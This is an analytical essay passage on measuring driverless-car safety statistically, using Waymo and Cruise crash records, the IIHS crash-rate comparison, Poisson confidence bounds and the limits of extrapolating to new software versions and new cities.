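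Cruise counted one such incident in 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the rate is about 1 in 26,000 turns. To show that the new software does better than 1 in 123,560, the fleet would need to complete about 370,000 turns without a repeat. Presumably nobody would be speeding in the turn lane during most of those turns, so the count would be a poor measure of how often the software fails when somebody is.

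### A truck that did not go where it pointed

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards straight along the shared turn lane in the middle of the road, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane on the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and its front left side hit the pickup, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024). The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed. Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) adds that neither car was carrying riders and nobody was hurt.

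According to Waymo, the software mispredicted the pickup's motion because the two joined vehicles persistently pointed in different directions. A pickup standing diagonally across a lane normally drives out of it, and the software presumably predicted something like that, but this one kept moving along the road at an angle. The software's mistake was to assume that a vehicle goes roughly where it points. That assumption is about vehicle dynamics, so better estimates of a driver's intent or attentiveness would not have helped.

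The second crash matters for the statistics because two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, whereas after one human driver hits an oddly towed truck, the next may well avoid it. Formulas that treat encounters as independent can therefore underestimate a fleet's crash risk.

Waymo discussed the crashes with NHTSA on 15 December. It updated all 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January, and filed the recall report in February.

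### Crashes per million miles

Investigators open files like these only after something has gone wrong, so the files can't show how often vehicles handle similar situations safely. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) therefore compares crash rates, using crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers.

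Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, which people seldom report to the police, so the researchers read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), these made up 22 per cent of 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged. Waymo vehicles were involved in 89 of them, including 64 in driverless operation.

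Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Smart Cities Dive reports that they had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, who covered about 222 billion miles in the same places and years. Waymo's rate corresponds to 64 crashes, which gives a 95 per cent upper limit of about 1.58 per million miles, still 61 per cent below the human rate. Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

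Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin. Waymo began limited operation in Austin only in 2024, so a few more or fewer crashes could have changed that result. Waymo's published figures for driving up to June 2026 include 21 million miles in Austin, with 84 per cent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. These figures measure a different outcome, but they suggest that the higher rate in Austin was largely due to chance.

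A 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, the latest peer-reviewed analysis of crash rates that Waymo lists, covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* puts that reduction at 96 per cent, and the reduction in suspected serious injuries at 85 per cent. Waymo has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million driverless miles.

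### The bound that mileage gives

An upper limit on the crash rate can be calculated from the number of crashes and the miles driven. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. This extends the rule of three to records that include crashes. The 95 per cent upper limit on the expected number of crashes over the distance driven is about 7.75 if 3 crashes were recorded, and about 206 if 182 were recorded.

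Waymo's published rates imply about 182 injury crashes, of which about 3 caused a serious injury or a death. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result, so the table includes both the lowest and highest possible numbers of deaths.

| Outcome | Crashes | Upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 182 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
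| Serious injury or death | About 3 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Death, if none of the 3 was fatal | 0 | 0.011 | – |
| Death, if all 3 were fatal | 3 | 0.029 | – |

The upper limits for injuries are far below the benchmarks, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. Traffic in the United States kills about 1.2 people per 100 million miles, and Waymo's upper limit would be 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles even if its record contained no fatal crashes. Showing a death rate one tenth of the US rate would take 2.5 billion miles without a death.

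None of these calculations uses a model of human behaviour. The fleet met drivers who texted, sped and ran red lights at the rates usual on those roads, and the count includes every resulting crash that meets the definition. The calculations therefore don't require choosing the contract's assumption about people or estimating P(A), the probability that people keep to it.

The record can also help to estimate p₂, the probability of safety when somebody breaks the assumption. At the earlier illustrative figure of 10 encounters per mile, 0.76 injury crashes per million miles is about 1 per 13 million encounters. If people break the assumption in at least 1 of every 10,000 encounters, then at most about 1 violation in 1,300 led to an injury crash, even if every such crash followed a violation. For injury crashes, p₂ would then be at least 0.9992, whereas a proof alone gives a lower bound of zero.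 The encounter and violation rates are invented, but an engineer could measure both.

### Which party broke a rule

Waymo counts every collision and doesn't publish who was at fault, which it argues is a legal question. Teoh and colleagues read the crash accounts individually and found that driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor. Waymo's vehicles rear-ended others at a rate 91 per cent below the human rate, and were rear-ended at a rate 40 per cent below it.

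Uber's test fleet had a similar record before the crash in Tempe. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33, another vehicle struck the test vehicle, and 25 of those were rear-end crashes. In two, the test vehicle did the striking, and in the other two, pedestrians vandalised it. A fleet can evidently have a good record by this measure despite a serious fault in how it predicts pedestrians.

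Waymo's figures for different crash types allow a rough estimate of how well its cars handle other people's violations. When two human drivers collide at an intersection, usually one of them is mainly responsible. A vehicle that never caused such a crash, but avoided other people's mistakes no better than a human does, would be in about half as many of these crashes as a human driver. The human benchmark for Waymo's mileage is 404 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, so that vehicle would have about 202, whereas Waymo's cars had 15. Most of the difference between 202 and 15 must come from avoiding crashes that other people would have caused, unless the benchmark is badly wrong.

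By contrast, Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against a benchmark of 169. If the benchmark cars were the ones hit from behind in half of those crashes, that would be about 85. Waymo's total therefore fits a vehicle that almost never runs into the car ahead but is hit from behind about as often as other cars. A car stopped at a red light can do little to avoid a distracted driver behind it. IIHS's 40 per cent reduction is more favourable, but it covers fewer miles and includes crashes without injuries.

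Two recent crashes show how much the outcome can depend on the other driver. The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection* describes how an oncoming car travelling at speed hit a stationary Waymo in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 and pushed it into another. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report of a September crash in Los Angeles, in which an SUV crossed three lanes at high speed and hit a Waymo head-on as the Waymo slowed to yield. Both crashes are too recent to be included in the figures above. A safety contract would probably excuse the Waymo in both cases, but a bound on harm has to include them.

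Insurance claims also indicate fault, because liability insurance covers harm for which the insured party is responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) discusses a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles, in which property-damage claims were 88 per cent lower and bodily-injury claims 92 per cent lower than for the overall driving population.

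### Disputes over the comparison

The most obvious weakness in the IIHS study is that somebody has to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. But the result doesn't seem to depend on a few borderline judgments. To match the human rate, Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes, 139 more than the researchers counted. Those additional crashes would equal nearly a quarter of all the crashes, from every company, that the researchers excluded as too minor. People also fail to report about half of their crashes, so the reported human rate is lower than the true rate.

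Waymo raises its human benchmark for injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32 per cent that people don't report. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may be wrong for a particular city. Without the adjustment, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent. Waymo's rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed is also 82 per cent below the human benchmark, without any adjustment for unreported crashes.

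Another objection is that a robotaxi has no driver to injure and often no passengers. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, inside or outside its vehicle, and that airbags deploy even when the car is empty. The airbag figures support this.

Some comparisons confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles that crashed. In the United States in 2022, there were about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Waymo's figures count its own vehicles, so the rate of crashed vehicles is the right comparison. Using the rate of crashes would make human drivers look about 1.8 times safer than they are.

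Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed. Police databases omit such vehicles too, so the comparison is fair, but neither count includes a car that brakes suddenly and causes two others to collide. A bound on all the harm a vehicle causes would have to include these cases.

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Waymo says it chose this group to measure the effect on present-day traffic. In the insurance study, claims for its cars were still 86 and 90 per cent lower than those for the latest generation of human-driven vehicles. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where in a city its cars drive, but not for the time of day, because it lacks data on how many miles people drive at each hour.

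The missing data are the most serious problem. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers it. IIHS judged 50 of Cruise's crashes to be police-reportable but couldn't calculate a rate without mileage. In a comment to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for standardised monthly mileage by location, and complained of duplicate records and crash accounts that companies had completely redacted. A company with a poor record has little reason to publish its mileage, so Waymo's results shouldn't be taken as typical of the industry. IIHS and Waymo found similar reductions in injury crashes (81 and 82 per cent), but both estimates rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

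### New software, new cities and new habits

A crash record puts an upper limit on future risk only if future driving resembles the driving recorded. Waymo's total combines miles from many versions of its software, because each version has too few to assess separately. If a new version drove 20 million miles without a serious-injury crash, the upper limit on its rate of such crashes would be 0.15 per million miles, not far below the human benchmark of 0.21. Miles from older versions are useful evidence if the new version behaves similarly, but mileage alone isn't enough to establish that it does.

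A repair can also fail without affecting the crash record. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has now opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the corrected software was fully deployed. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so hundreds of millions of miles of crash data would not have revealed the problem. Here a child relies on the vehicle to follow the rule, which reverses the usual roles in a safety contract.

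When a company starts driving in a new city, it has few miles there from which to estimate its crash rate. Waymo has driven 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area without a serious-injury crash, which its charts show as a 100 per cent reduction. Human drivers at the benchmark rate would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, with about a 15 per cent chance of having none. One city's rate is also a poor guide to another's, because the human benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco.

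Waymo is preparing to drive without a human specialist in Denver, and plans to enter London, Munich and Singapore. The cities in its crash record get little or no snow, and traffic in all of them keeps to the right, unlike in London and Singapore. The published comparison also leaves out freeways. Applying the bound to the new cities or to freeways is therefore an extrapolation, though a careful company can begin with a small fleet and watch for early signs of trouble.

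People could change how they behave around driverless cars even if the roads and software stay the same. During the IIHS study, Waymo's driverless cars drove about 1 in every 4,400 miles in the areas studied, so most people rarely met one. If that share rose to 1 in 10, many more drivers would learn whether they can cut in front of these cars, and present crash rates could not show how well the vehicles would handle that change.
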